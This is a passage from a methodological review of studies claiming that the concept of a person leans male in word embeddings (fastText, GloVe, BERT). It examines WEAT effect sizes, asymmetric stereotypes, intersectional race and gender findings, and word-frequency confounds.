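They call this a "medium" effect because a common rule of thumb in psychology puts medium at 0.5 and a more recent guideline puts it at 0.36. Those rules come from research in which the standard deviation measures how much people vary, but here it measures how much the chosen words vary. The same difference of 0.017 would have produced a larger d if the list had contained only close synonyms of "person", because the scores would have varied less, and a smaller d if the list had been more mixed. The label "medium" is therefore a poor guide to how strong the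 bias is in the language or in anyone's mind.

### Why 1.24 is on a different scale

Bailey and colleagues mention that some gender stereotypes in embeddings are larger than the male default. They cite d = 1.24 for the association of science with men and the arts with women, from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). This figure measures something different from the figure for the male default, so although it is more than twice as large, it doesn't show that the stereotype is more than twice as strong.

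Caliskan and colleagues used the word-embedding association test, or WEAT, which they modelled on the implicit association test. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), lists the words. There were eight for science (such as "physics", "NASA" and "experiment"), eight for the arts (such as "poetry", "Shakespeare" and "dance"), eight male terms and eight female terms. The test first calculates a difference for each science or arts word:

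s(word) = average similarity to male terms − average similarity to female terms

It then takes the difference between the two groups and divides by the standard deviation of s across all 16 words:

d = (average s of science words − average s of arts words) / standard deviation of s

The first study by Bailey and colleagues uses only one subtraction, the men's score minus the women's. The WEAT adds a second, which removes any lean that the two groups of words share. Suppose s is 0.03 for every science word and −0.03 for every arts word, a gap of 0.06. If all 16 words were 0.017 closer to male terms, the values would become 0.047 and −0.013, but the gap would still be 0.06 and d would not change. The people = men hypothesis predicts a general lean towards men, and a WEAT cannot detect that lean if it affects both groups equally.

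The two versions of d also use different standard deviations. The WEAT divides by how much the differences vary from word to word, while the first study divides by how much the similarity scores themselves vary. Dividing the 0.017 by the estimated standard deviation of the differences, 0.022, would give about 0.8 instead of 0.465. Even 0.8 would not be comparable with 1.24, because of the second subtraction.

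The WEAT score mostly reflects how cleanly the two groups of words separate, so a very small gap can also produce a high score. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, proved that the score always lies between −2 and 2. It reaches these limits only when all the words within each group have the same difference. In the example above, s is 0.03 for every science word and −0.03 for every arts word, so the standard deviation is 0.03 and d is 0.06 / 0.03 = 2. If the values were 0.003 and −0.003, the gap would be ten times smaller and d would still be 2.

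*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) describes the extreme case of one word in each group. The numerator is then the difference between two values of s, and the standard deviation is half the size of that difference. The result is therefore 2 or −2 whenever the two values differ, however slightly.

The two figures do not show whether the stereotype about science or the male default is stronger, partly because the studies used different methods. Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe embeddings, not fastText, and their eight female terms for this test were three pronouns, such as "her", and five family words, such as "sister". The family words belong to one of the areas that Bailey and colleagues excluded. Caliskan and colleagues also warn against comparing their effect sizes with those from experiments on people, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words. The same caution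 applies to d = 0.465.

### The replication with GloVe

Bailey and colleagues repeated the study with the same word lists and GloVe embeddings. They preregistered this replication, publicly recording their hypothesis, methods and analyses before they extracted the new embeddings. The men's scores averaged 0.19 and the women's 0.15, a difference of 0.04 (p < 0.001, d = 0.67).

This makes it unlikely that the original result came from some peculiarity of fastText. One such peculiarity is that fastText can build a word's embedding from pieces of its spelling, and "human" and "humankind" contain "man". ("Woman" does too, which would have weakened any such effect.) GloVe ignores spelling and learns from which words occur together, and it produced a larger difference. The larger difference does not necessarily mean that GloVe's embeddings are more biased, because the two programs spread words out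 differently and a gap of 0.04 in one may not equal the same gap in the other.

The preregistration also limits how far the researchers could have tried several analyses and reported the most favourable one. But it protects the replication better than the original study, and it does not make the choice of words independent, because Bailey and colleagues already knew that these lists produced the predicted result with fastText. They published all their data, scripts and preregistrations, so anyone can repeat the analysis with other words.

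The two sets of embeddings probably came from different copies of the web, although the *Supplementary online materials* describe them as coming from the same text. Stanford NLP offers two sets of GloVe embeddings trained on Common Crawl, one on 42 billion tokens and one on 840 billion, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were already using the larger one in August 2016. The snapshot behind the fastText embeddings dates from May 2017. If Bailey and colleagues used either of the GloVe files, the replication used an older collection of pages as well as a different program. It would then be a somewhat stronger check than they claimed, although many of the same websites would appear in both collections.

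### Checks on the word lists

Three further analyses test whether the result depends on particular words. Bailey and colleagues ran each of them with both sets of embeddings.

The first gives more weight to the words for people that the coders had rated as a better fit. "Beings" and "group", which had no ratings, received the average. If marginal words such as "citizenry" and "tribe" had produced the result, the difference should have shrunk. It grew slightly relative to the variation in the scores:

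| Embeddings | Men's scores | Women's scores | d, equal weights | d, weighted by fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| GloVe | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The male lean is therefore at least as strong among the most typical words for people. The weights applied only to the words for people, so the analysis does not show whether marginal words on the gendered lists, such as "fella" (rated 5.33) or "lassie" (6.00), affected the result.

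In a leave-one-out analysis, Bailey and colleagues repeated the comparison 30 times, each time without one of the words for people, and then did the same for each of the 74 words for men and women. The results were similar each time, so the finding does not depend on any single word, not even "he" or "man".

Removing words one at a time cannot rule out the influence of a group of related words. For example, five of the 30 words for people are forms of "human", so leaving one out still leaves the other four. The same is true of the old-fashioned words on the women's list. Bailey and colleagues did remove the masculine generics and their female counterparts as a group.

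The standard error in the main model reflects the variation among the 30 words for people, but the model treats the two gendered lists as fixed. Any division of the 74 gendered words into two lists might produce a gap of this size, just because some words are closer to "person" than others. For their last analysis, Bailey and colleagues tested this by shuffling the words between the lists at random 10,000 times, so that "he" sometimes counted as a word for women, and running the model again after each shuffle.

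In the made-up example, there are six ways to divide "he", "guy", "she" and "gal" into a pair for men and a pair for women. The correct division gives a difference of 0.02. Swapping "guy" with "she" gives −0.007, and swapping "guy" with "gal" gives 0. The other three divisions reverse the labels of these, which changes only the sign. Only one division in six gives a difference as large as 0.02, which could easily happen by chance, so four words are too few for a convincing test. With 74 words there are more than 10²¹ possible divisions, so Bailey and colleagues took a random sample of them.

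With the real lists, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced a difference as large as the original (p < 0.001), and the GloVe embeddings gave a similar result. The gap therefore depends on separating the words for men from the words for women.

That line could still coincide with some other difference between the lists. If the words for women were rarer, more old-fashioned or more often about young people, that difference would make the correct labels stand out from the shuffled ones. Bailey and colleagues tested word frequency separately. They did not report a test for age or style, and both lists contain many words for young people, such as "boyhood", "schoolboy", "girlish" and "lass". Repeating the test with only adult, everyday words such as "man", "men", "woman" and "women" would show how much of the gap remains.

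## Are women described as women and men as people? Traits, verbs and race

Words such as "person" and "somebody" name people without describing what they are like or what they do, so Bailey and colleagues ran two further studies on trait words and one on verbs. If the concept of a person is closer to the concept of men than of women, trait words and verbs should also be closer to the words for men than to the words for women.

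Bailey and colleagues also predicted that stereotypes in collective concepts would be asymmetrical, with a stereotype of women and none of men. If men stand for people in general, words for men should appear in contexts similar to those of any human trait, including both "brave" and "compassionate". Words for women should appear in contexts more similar to those of "compassionate", a trait stereotypical of women, than to those of "brave". Psychologists often find symmetrical stereotypes instead, in which people think of women as more compassionate than brave and of men as more brave than compassionate.

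### Two lists of traits and one of verbs

Study 2A used 538 adjectives, from "abrupt" to "zestful", taken from a list widely used in personality psychology. Six coders who did not know the hypothesis judged whether each trait was stereotypical of women, of men or of neither. Each coder judged half the list, so three coders judged each trait. All three agreed on a stereotype for 145 traits, and the test of the second prediction uses only those.

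Study 2B used 178 traits, 89 for each gender, from five published lists of gender stereotypes based on ratings by thousands of participants. The combined list mixes surveys from different decades, with some odd results. "Intelligent" and "unintelligent" both count as stereotypical of women, and "opinionated" is a male trait here but a female one in Study 2A. Many traits, such as "shy" and "aggressive", appear in both studies, so Study 2B is only partly independent of Study 2A.

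Study 3 used a list of verbs that Hoyle and colleagues had extracted from Wikipedia because the verbs' subjects or objects tended to be of one gender. In Wikipedia, for example, women "giggle" more often than men, and men "kill" more often than women. The labels therefore come from usage rather than opinion. The list has 252 entries but only 211 different verbs, because some appear more than once. "Win" counts as a female verb when a woman is its object and as a male verb when a man is its subject. But fastText has only one vector for "win", so the verb adds identical scores to both sides of the comparison, which makes any stereotype look weaker.

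Each trait or verb received a men's score and a women's score, as in the first study. For the second prediction, Bailey and colleagues calculated a slope for each gender:

slope = average score of male-stereotyped words − average score of female-stereotyped words

A negative slope for the words for women means that those words are closer to traits like "compassionate" than to traits like "brave". In the table, the labels "male-stereotyped" and "female-stereotyped" also apply to the verbs from Wikipedia.

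| | Study 2A (traits) | Study 2B (traits) | Study 3 (verbs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall lean towards men | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Effect size of the lean (d) | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Slope for words for men | 0.003 (p = 0.733) | 0.002 (p = 0.807) | −0.008 (p = 0.128) |
| Slope for words for women | −0.016 (p = 0.039) | −0.014 (p = 0.049) | −0.022 (p < 0.001) |
| Difference between the slopes | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.014 |

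The overall lean towards men supports the first prediction. It was significant in all three studies (p < 0.001) and also appeared with GloVe embeddings, with effect sizes of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.40. Study 2B is the most useful here because its list has as many female stereotypes as male ones, so the lean cannot come from a surplus of male stereotypes like "aggressive".

The slopes also appear to support the second prediction. In each study, the words for women were reliably closer to the female-stereotyped words, while the words for men showed no reliable difference. The difference between the slopes (an interaction) was also highly significant each time. For the verbs, this difference did not depend reliably on whether they were positive or negative, or on whether the man or woman was the subject or the object. Bailey and colleagues concluded that the concept of women is associated specifically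 with female stereotypes, while the concept of men is associated with a broader range of traits and actions. The *Supplementary online materials* state more strongly that the stereotyping in the data "was driven by stereotypes about women, not men".

### Why a WEAT cannot reveal an asymmetry

As a check, Bailey and colleagues also ran the word-embedding association test (WEAT) on the same data. They reproduced the stereotypes found in earlier research, with effect sizes of 0.67, 0.57 and 0.64. They point out that earlier researchers would have missed an asymmetry because the WEAT is a difference between two differences.

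The first difference, s, is a trait's men's score minus its women's score. The test adds up s over the male-stereotyped traits and subtracts the total for the female-stereotyped traits:

WEAT = Σ s(male-stereotyped traits) − Σ s(female-stereotyped traits)

(The formula in the *Supplementary online materials* has the two groups of traits in the opposite order, which would reverse the sign of the results.) The WEAT effect size is the difference between the averages, instead of the totals, divided by the standard deviation of s.

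In the made-up scores below, both genders have a stereotype in the first case, only women have one in the second, and only men in the third.

| | Men, male traits | Men, female traits | Women, male traits | Women, female traits | Slope for men | Slope for women | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Women only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
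| Men only | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The double difference in the first row is (0.15 − 0.13) − (0.13 − 0.15) = 0.04, and it is also 0.04 in the other two rows. Rearranging the terms gives the slope for men minus the slope for women. A WEAT therefore measures the difference between the two slopes, and any pair of slopes with a difference of 0.04 produces the same result.

The same is true of the interaction, because it is also the slope for men minus the slope for women. The published figures for Study 2B confirm this. With 89 traits on each side and an interaction of 0.016, the WEAT should be about 89 × 0.016 = 1.42, and Bailey and colleagues report 1.41. Their highly significant interactions therefore show, as the WEAT does, that the embeddings contain gender stereotypes, but not that those stereotypes are asymmetrical.

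Something similar may explain why stereotypes look symmetrical in surveys. Bailey and colleagues note that researchers typically ask whether a characteristic is more true of women or of men. Someone who answers "women" for "compassionate" has therefore rated it as less typical of men. The implicit association test also relies on comparison, since its score is a difference between two differences. People's stereotypes might turn out to be asymmetrical too if researchers measured them without a direct comparison.

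Another weakness of the WEAT is that the choice of gendered words can reverse the result. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, "door" was more male than "curtain" when the gendered words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Long lists like those of Bailey and colleagues reduce this problem because no single pair determines the result.

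### A symmetrical stereotype can produce the same slopes

The remaining evidence for an asymmetry is the separate slopes. In Study 2A, the slope for women differs significantly from zero and the slope for men does not, but this does not show that one is reliably larger than the other. The p-value for women is 0.039, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, and both slopes have a standard error of 0.007.

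Suppose instead that the stereotypes are perfectly symmetrical, so that words for men lean towards male traits by an amount g and words for women lean towards female traits by the same amount. Suppose also that one set of traits is closer to all gendered words, male and female, by an amount h. The slopes in Study 2A would then be

men: h + g = 0.003

women: h − g = −0.016

The solution is g = 0.0095 and h = −0.0065. The published slopes are exactly what would result from a symmetrical stereotype of 0.0095 in each direction plus a shift of 0.0065 that brings female-stereotyped traits closer to words for both genders. The shift cancels most of the stereotype of men and adds to the stereotype of women. This arithmetic on the published figures does not show that the symmetrical account is correct.

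The test that would decide whether the slopes are asymmetrical is whether they add up to zero, as they would if they were equal and opposite. Bailey and colleagues do not report it, but the standard errors they give are enough for an estimate:

SE(sum)² = 2 × SE(men)² + 2 × SE(women)² − SE(difference)²

For Study 2A, the variance of the sum is 2 × 0.007² + 2 × 0.007² − 0.004² = 0.00018, so its standard error is about 0.013.

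| | Sum of the slopes | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2A (traits) | −0.013 | 0.013 |
| Study 2B (traits) | −0.012 | 0.013 |
| Study 3 (verbs) | −0.030 | 0.010 |

In both studies of traits, the sum is only about one standard error from zero, so the results are compatible with either a symmetrical stereotype or a stereotype of women alone. For verbs, the sum is three standard errors from zero. Rounding in the published figures is unlikely to explain this, so the slopes for verbs seem to be asymmetrical.

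However, the asymmetry for verbs does not quite match the prediction that words for men would be equally close to male and female verbs. In Study 3 they were slightly closer to the female verbs, though not significantly. In the replication with GloVe the difference was significant, with a slope of −0.02 (p = 0.008). *Supplementary online materials* acknowledges this as a departure from Study 3 and notes that the slope for women was much steeper, at −0.04. A male default does not explain why "he" would be closer to "giggle" than to "kill", but a shift that affects both genders does.

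The next table splits the slopes from all six analyses into the symmetrical stereotype (g) and the shared shift (h). The numbers are in standard deviations because raw scores from fastText and GloVe are not comparable.

| | Slope for men | Slope for women | Stereotype (g) | Shift (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText, Study 2A | 0.06 | −0.34 | 0.20 | −0.14 |
| fastText, Study 2B | 0.04 | −0.30 | 0.17 | −0.13 |
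| fastText, Study 3 | −0.20 | −0.54 | 0.17 | −0.37 |
| GloVe, Study 2A | 0.07 | −0.35 | 0.21 | −0.14 |
| GloVe, Study 2B | −0.17 | −0.55 | 0.19 | −0.36 |
| GloVe, Study 3 | −0.35 | −0.66 | 0.16 | −0.51 |

If there were no stereotype of men, the slope for men would be zero and the last two columns would cancel out in every row. They nearly do in three rows. In the others, the shift is about two or three times as large as the stereotype. The estimates are imprecise (each fastText shift has a standard error of roughly 0.12 to 0.15), so some of this variation could be chance. Still, the stereotype stays between 0.16 and 0.21 while the shift varies much more, which suggests that the two have different causes. When Bailey and colleagues removed masculine generics such as "he" and "man" along with their female counterparts, all six slopes for men became negative. Three were close to zero, and only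 the GloVe slope for verbs was significantly different from zero.

The shift could come simply from which words apply only to people. "Giggle", "kiss" and "weep", on the female list, nearly always involve a person, while "restore", "found" and "exempt", on the male list, often involve buildings, companies or taxes. Verbs like "giggle" should therefore be closer to both "he" and "she" than verbs like "restore". Some words are close to both genders. *English colour terms carry gender and valence biases* scored words separately for their similarity to the concepts of male and female, and "happy" was closer to each concept than 95 percent of common words were. Subtracting one score from the other would have hidden this.

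Researchers could test whether the shift is related to a male default by calculating a third slope, for words such as "person" and "somebody". If men stand for people, this slope should match the slope for men, which is 0.003 in Study 2A. If the stereotypes are symmetrical and the shift comes from the traits themselves, the third slope should be halfway between the slopes for men and women, at −0.0065. Bailey and colleagues already have the word lists and embeddings needed.

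Some of the difference between the slopes may come from word frequency rather than stereotype. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) found that in ready-made GloVe embeddings, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words tend to lean male and rarer words tend to lean female. Frequency could therefore contribute to the difference if the male-stereotyped traits are more common words than the female-stereotyped ones. Bailey and colleagues compared the frequency of their words for men and women, but do not report a comparison for traits or verbs. Frequency is less likely to explain the overall lean towards men in Study 2A, because many of its 538 traits are rare words, such as "imperturbable" and "indefatigable", which should lean female by this pattern.

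### Gender combined with race

"Woman" and "man" cover people of every race, so these averages could hide large differences between racial groups. Bailey and Williams, with Poddar and Cimpian, examined this in *Intersectional Male-Centric and White-Centric Biases in Collective Concepts* (2024, in print 2025). They again used word embeddings from Common Crawl, and tested whether the concept of a person is closer to men than to women, and whether the concept of a woman is closer to women than the concept of a man is to men. The second result would mean that women are the more gendered group. This second test compares two similarities directly, so it avoids the problem with double differences.

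The results supported both hypotheses. The bias was stronger for Hispanic and White people than for Asian people, so a single figure for "men" and "women" overstates it for some groups and understates it for others. The concepts of a person, a woman and a man were also all more closely associated with White people.

The bias may be weaker for Asian people because many Americans associate being Asian with being female and being Black with being male. *Asian Men and Black Women Hold Weaker Race Gender Associations* reports this pattern in how White and Hispanic participants moved a computer mouse while choosing an answer. The pattern was weaker among Asian men and Black women, who don't fit it themselves. If writers see Asian men as less typical of men, they may be less inclined to treat them as the standard person. This is a guess, because the experiment did not involve embeddings or the concept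 of a person.

The survey of attitudes by Phills and colleagues only partly agrees with these results. It also found no male default for East Asian people, but attitudes towards White people were closer to those towards White women than to those towards White men. Attitudes towards a group may not match the contexts in which people write about it.

Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, used a different method to combine gender with race and class. Their main analysis used GloVe embeddings trained on 840 billion words from Common Crawl and 100 traits, the 50 most positive and 50 most negative from a longer list. For each trait, they subtracted its average similarity to words for women from its average similarity to words for men, and did the same with words for Black and White people. They plotted the traits with gender on one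 axis and race on the other, then counted how many fell in each quadrant. A trait closer to men than to women and closer to White people than to Black people, for example, fell in the quadrant for White men.

White men had 59 percent of the traits and Black women 5 percent. Charlesworth and colleagues repeated the analysis with embeddings from Wikipedia and with BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. For BERT, they put the group words into short sentences such as "This is a rich black man" and extracted vectors in three ways. The table gives the percentage of traits in each quadrant.

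| Source of the vectors | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 59 | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 46 | 21 | 10 | 23 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 40 | 24 | 15 | 21 |
| BERT, first part of each group word | 26 | 61 | 7 | 6 |
| BERT, whole group words | 35 | 56 | 2 | 7 |
| BERT, group words without the sentence | 27 | 45 | 9 | 19 |

In the three sets of ordinary word embeddings, men have 55 to 65 percent of the traits, which agrees with the overall lean in Studies 2A and 2B. The finding about Black women is less stable. They have the fewest traits in the Common Crawl embeddings, but in both Wikipedia sets they have more than Black men, and in one of these they also have more than White women.

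This method gives each trait a single gender difference, so it keeps the general lean towards men that a WEAT removes. Like a WEAT, it doesn't show whether words for men or words for women are responsible for the difference. It also ignores the size of the difference. A trait that is closer to men by 0.001 counts as much as one that is closer by 0.1, so a slight lean across many traits can produce a large majority that count as closer to men.

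The method also doesn't look for traits specific to Black women. Their quadrant contains traits that are closer to Black than to White people and closer to women than to men. In the Common Crawl results, 65 percent of traits are closer to men than to women, and 89 percent are closer to White than to Black people. If race and gender were independent, White men would have 0.65 × 0.89 = 58 percent of traits and Black women 0.35 × 0.11 = 4 percent, close to the published 59 and 5 percent. The gap between the two groups therefore comes from combining a gender bias with a larger race bias. Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that crossing two separate scales may not suit theories that treat combined identities as more than the sum of their parts.

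The size of the racial bias is uncertain, because "black" and "white" are also colours, and the words for White people include "American". In English web text, "American" may be close to many traits for reasons that have little to do with race. Charlesworth and colleagues used lists of words to reduce such problems, and their overall conclusions were similar whether they used four words per group or twelve.

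The traits in the quadrant for White men occur about 14,000 times per billion words on average, and those for White women about 5,900 times, even after evening out the number of traits in each quadrant. Charlesworth and colleagues interpret this as further androcentrism, with the most ordinary descriptions going to the most powerful group. But *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* found that common words in GloVe embeddings tend to lean male in general, so the pattern could be partly an artefact of word frequency.

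Charlesworth and colleagues checked their method against United States labour statistics for 143 occupations. Women's two quadrants held 42 percent of occupations in the statistics but only 29 percent in the embeddings. Across all four quadrants, the difference between the embeddings and the statistics fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The method put 57 percent of occupations in the correct quadrant, which was not reliably better than chance. This rose to 69 percent, significantly above chance, for occupations with a clear majority of one gender and race. No such statistics exist for traits, and many traits may be as ambiguous as the occupations that the method got wrong.

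The largest exception is BERT, where women have 63 to 67 percent of the traits and White women have the most in all three versions. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that BERT represents the phrase as a whole, so an unexpected combination of a powerful and a less powerful group, such as "rich" and "woman", stands out and becomes associated with more traits. They proposed this after seeing the results and did not test it. They also changed several things at once when they moved from single words to sentences, so the reversal could come from the model, its training text or the way they extracted the vectors.

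## From similar usage to a biased concept: testing the inference

Bailey and colleagues measured how people use words and drew a conclusion about how a community thinks of a person. Four claims connect the two:

1. People use words like "person" more like words for men than like words for women.
2. Words with similar uses express similar concepts.
3. Nothing irrelevant to the concept of a person, such as how often a word occurs, produces the difference.
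4. The text is a fair sample of the community's language.

If all four are true, the collective concept of a person leans towards men, but if any one is false, the others cannot make up for it. For example, a very reliable difference could still come from word frequency, and a real bias in English could be missing from Turkish.

### Do words for people lean male more than other words do?

The difference in the embeddings is hard to dispute. It appeared with both fastText and GloVe, and randomly shuffling the gendered words almost never produced a difference as large. But the shuffles only moved words like "he" and "she" between the lists and left the words for people unchanged, so they do not show that the difference is specific to words for people. None of the studies includes words unrelated to people, such as "carpet" or "Tuesday". If those words were also closer to words for men, then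 closeness alone would not be enough to show that the concept of a person is biased toward men.

Many ordinary words are indeed closer to male words than to female ones. *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) examined fastText embeddings from the same May 2017 crawl and GloVe embeddings from an older one. It compared the most frequent words in each vocabulary, whatever their meaning, with eight male words (such as "he", "man" and "son") and eight female ones. The table gives the percentage that were closer to the male words.

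| Words examined | fastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most frequent | 83 | 93 |
| 1,000 most frequent | 65 | 77 |
| 10,000 most frequent | 58 | 65 |
| 100,000 most frequent | 57 | 55 |

The standard error in the first study by Bailey and colleagues implies that about 24 of their 30 words for people leaned male in fastText. Thirty words drawn at random from the 1,000 most frequent would include 19 or 20 that lean male on average, and 24 or more about 6 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that words for people lean male somewhat more often than other common words. The comparison is also rough, because the two studies used different gendered words and some of the words for people, such as "citizenry", are rare.

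Caliskan and colleagues interpret the general lean as a masculine default in everyday English. On that view, the lean is androcentrism on a larger scale, not a rival explanation. But it could also arise because the web contains more text about men, or because of how embeddings treat frequent words. In either case, the lean would not be evidence of how anyone conceives of a person.

*English colour terms carry gender and valence biases* compares the gender scores of words such as "pink" with those of the 100,000 most frequent words in the same text. Researchers could use the public fastText vectors to make this missing comparison for "person" and "somebody". The male lean of words for people is well established, but without that comparison, its connection to the concept of a person in particular is not.

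### Does similar usage mean similar concepts?

Bailey told Scientific American that we can understand how people represent "person" by looking at the words they often use around it. This assumes that cosine similarity is a sound measure of similar usage, and that similar usage reflects similar thinking.

Researchers at Netflix and Cornell University have questioned the measure. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that in some simple models, the same training text is compatible with many different sets of cosine similarities. A made-up example shows how this can happen. fastText predicts words from the dot products between its word vectors (v) and neighbour vectors (u). Doubling the first number in every v and halving the first number in every u leaves all those dot products unchanged, so the predictions stay the same.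 The cosines between the v vectors do not:

| | "person" | "he" | "she" | cos("person", "he") | cos("person", "she") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First number doubled | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Second number doubled | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 4) | 0.95 | 0.98 |

"Person" is equally close to both pronouns in the first row, closer to "he" in the second and closer to "she" in the third, although all three sets of vectors would predict text equally well. The set a program learns depends on details of its training. Steck and colleagues studied linear models, which they could solve exactly, but warn that similar effects could make cosines arbitrary in more complex models too.

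In practice, the cosines from fastText and GloVe are not arbitrary. Both programs place "scientist" near "researcher", and Caliskan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gender scores of occupations closely followed the proportions of men and women in them. If the result were an accident of training, it would also have had to favour men in both programs. But these checks involve differences much larger than 0.017, so they show that the measure works in general, not that it is accurate to the second decimal place.

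It is harder to infer what writers think from how they use words. Suppose that a news site reports crime accurately. Most of the people in its stories are men, so "man" often appears near "arrested" and "armed". "Person" appears near the same words whenever a reporter leaves out the suspect's gender. The two words would then have similar embeddings because of who commits crimes and what counts as news, even if every reporter considered women and men equally typical people.

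Bailey and colleagues partly answer this by defining a collective concept to include ideas embedded in social systems and historical traditions. By this definition, the pattern in crime reporting is part of the collective concept of a person, whatever the reporters think. The claim that similar usage reflects similar collective concepts is then almost true by definition, because researchers extract collective concepts from a community's language.

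The same definition weakens the conclusion. If "the concept of a person is biased" means only that people write about persons and men in similar ways, it does not follow that they think of persons as men. Bailey and colleagues also make a cautious claim about thought, writing that speakers "to some extent presumably" think this way. That presumption depends on the psychological experiments, in which most people imagined a typical person as a man but the average face they had in mind looked female. The embeddings add evidence about a far larger group of writers, but they cannot establish what those writers were thinking.

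### Word frequency

Because "he" is generally more common than "she", an effect of word frequency could look like a male default. To test for this, Bailey and colleagues ranked their 74 gendered words from most to least frequent in Common Crawl. The words for men had an average rank of 35.39 and the words for women 39.50, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.416; *Supplementary online materials*). The researchers concluded that frequency could not explain their result.

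These averages are average ranks in the combined list of 74 gendered words. (The two sets of ranks add up to 2,775, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 74.) The test ignores the size of the differences in frequency, so a word three times as frequent as the next one is still only one place ahead of it.

Word counts from Wikipedia show that a rank test can miss a large difference in frequency. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* reports how often 16 common gendered words occur in the English Wikipedia of April 2021. "He" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. The eight male words together occur 24.8 million times and the eight female words 8.4 million, a ratio of about three to one. Yet the same kind of rank test shows no significant difference between the two groups (average ranks of 7.1 and 9.9, p ≈ 0.28). The result for Common Crawl therefore does not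 show that its pages mention men and women equally often. Like the test, however, the main analysis gives every gendered word the same weight, so the total number of mentions matters less than how much more frequent each word for men is than a comparable word for women. Ranks do not show the size of that difference.

Embeddings are less accurate for rarer words, so if words for women were rarer, their embeddings would be noisier. Bailey and colleagues' second reply was that noise would make words for people systematically closer to words for men only if it shifted the embeddings in one direction.

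Later experiments showed that frequency does skew measured gender bias in one direction. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* reports a test in which all the words in Wikipedia were shuffled. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but removes its context, so any remaining gender bias must come from the method. With both GloVe and skip-gram, a relative of fastText, the most frequent words still leaned male.

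Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, then tested fastText itself. They found that in shuffled text, frequent words have similar vectors just because they are frequent. Each occurs beside a broad, random mix of words, so their contexts do little to distinguish them. This happened under all 78 combinations of training settings they tried across the three programs. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) had already warned that words of similar frequency appear more alike than their meanings justify.

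They also changed the frequency of "he" directly by randomly deleting Wikipedia sentences that contained it, until it occurred one million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed above three million. Random deletion leaves the typical contexts of "he" unchanged. They then compared the similarity of about 4,400 words to "she" and to "he". In fastText, words of every frequency moved towards "she" as "he" became rarer, and eventually all of them leaned female. In GloVe, common words moved towards whichever pronoun was more common, so far that "war" and "battle" could seem more female than "hostess".

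This undermines the argument about noise. If words for men are more frequent in Common Crawl than comparable words for women, frequency alone would bring common words like "people" and "they" closer to the words for men. But Valentini and colleagues did not test the word lists from the 2022 study, so we don't know how much frequency affects the gap of 0.017. Their most extreme case, in which "she" is over 300 times as common as "he", is also far more imbalanced than any ordinary text.

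The direction of the error depends on the model. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that in BERT, cosine similarity understates how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) attributes this to the greater length of those words' vectors, since the cosine formula divides by length, and proposes a correction. This might help explain why, in Charlesworth and colleagues' study of gender and race, traits leaned towards women in BERT but towards men in ordinary embeddings. If words for men are more frequent, BERT would understate their similarity to common traits. This is speculation, because the study's test of BERT also differed in other ways.

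One alternative measure avoids most of the problem. It uses simple counts of which words occur near each other:

bias = log [ P("person" near a word for men) / P("person" near a word for women) ]

Each probability is the share of words near the male or female words that are "person". If that share is 3 in 1,000 for men and 2 in 1,000 for women, the bias is log 1.5, a positive value that indicates a male lean. Doubling the number of sentences about men would not change it. In shuffled text, this measure showed no clear relationship with frequency, although it still leaned slightly male. However, it counts only words that occur together, so it misses words that are similar because they share neighbours.

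A more direct check would be to train fastText on a shuffled copy of the same web pages and repeat the first study. Any gap between the men's and women's scores in the shuffled text would come from frequency, and researchers could compare it with 0.017.

### Masculine generics

To check whether masculine generics explain the result, Bailey and colleagues removed seven words for men ("he", "hes", "him", "himself", "his", "man" and "man's") and the seven corresponding words for women. The difference remained, and its size hardly changed in fastText:

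| Embeddings | d, all gendered words | d, without generics and their counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GloVe | 0.67 | 0.76 |

The words for men still include "men" and "guys", although people use both for mixed groups, as in "all men are mortal" or "see you later, guys". These two words are unlikely to account for the result. The remaining gap in fastText is about 0.016, averaged over 29 words for men. For "men" and "guys" to produce all of it, each would have to be about 0.23 closer to the words for people than its female counterpart is, a difference larger than the average similarity of all the words for men, which is 0.15.

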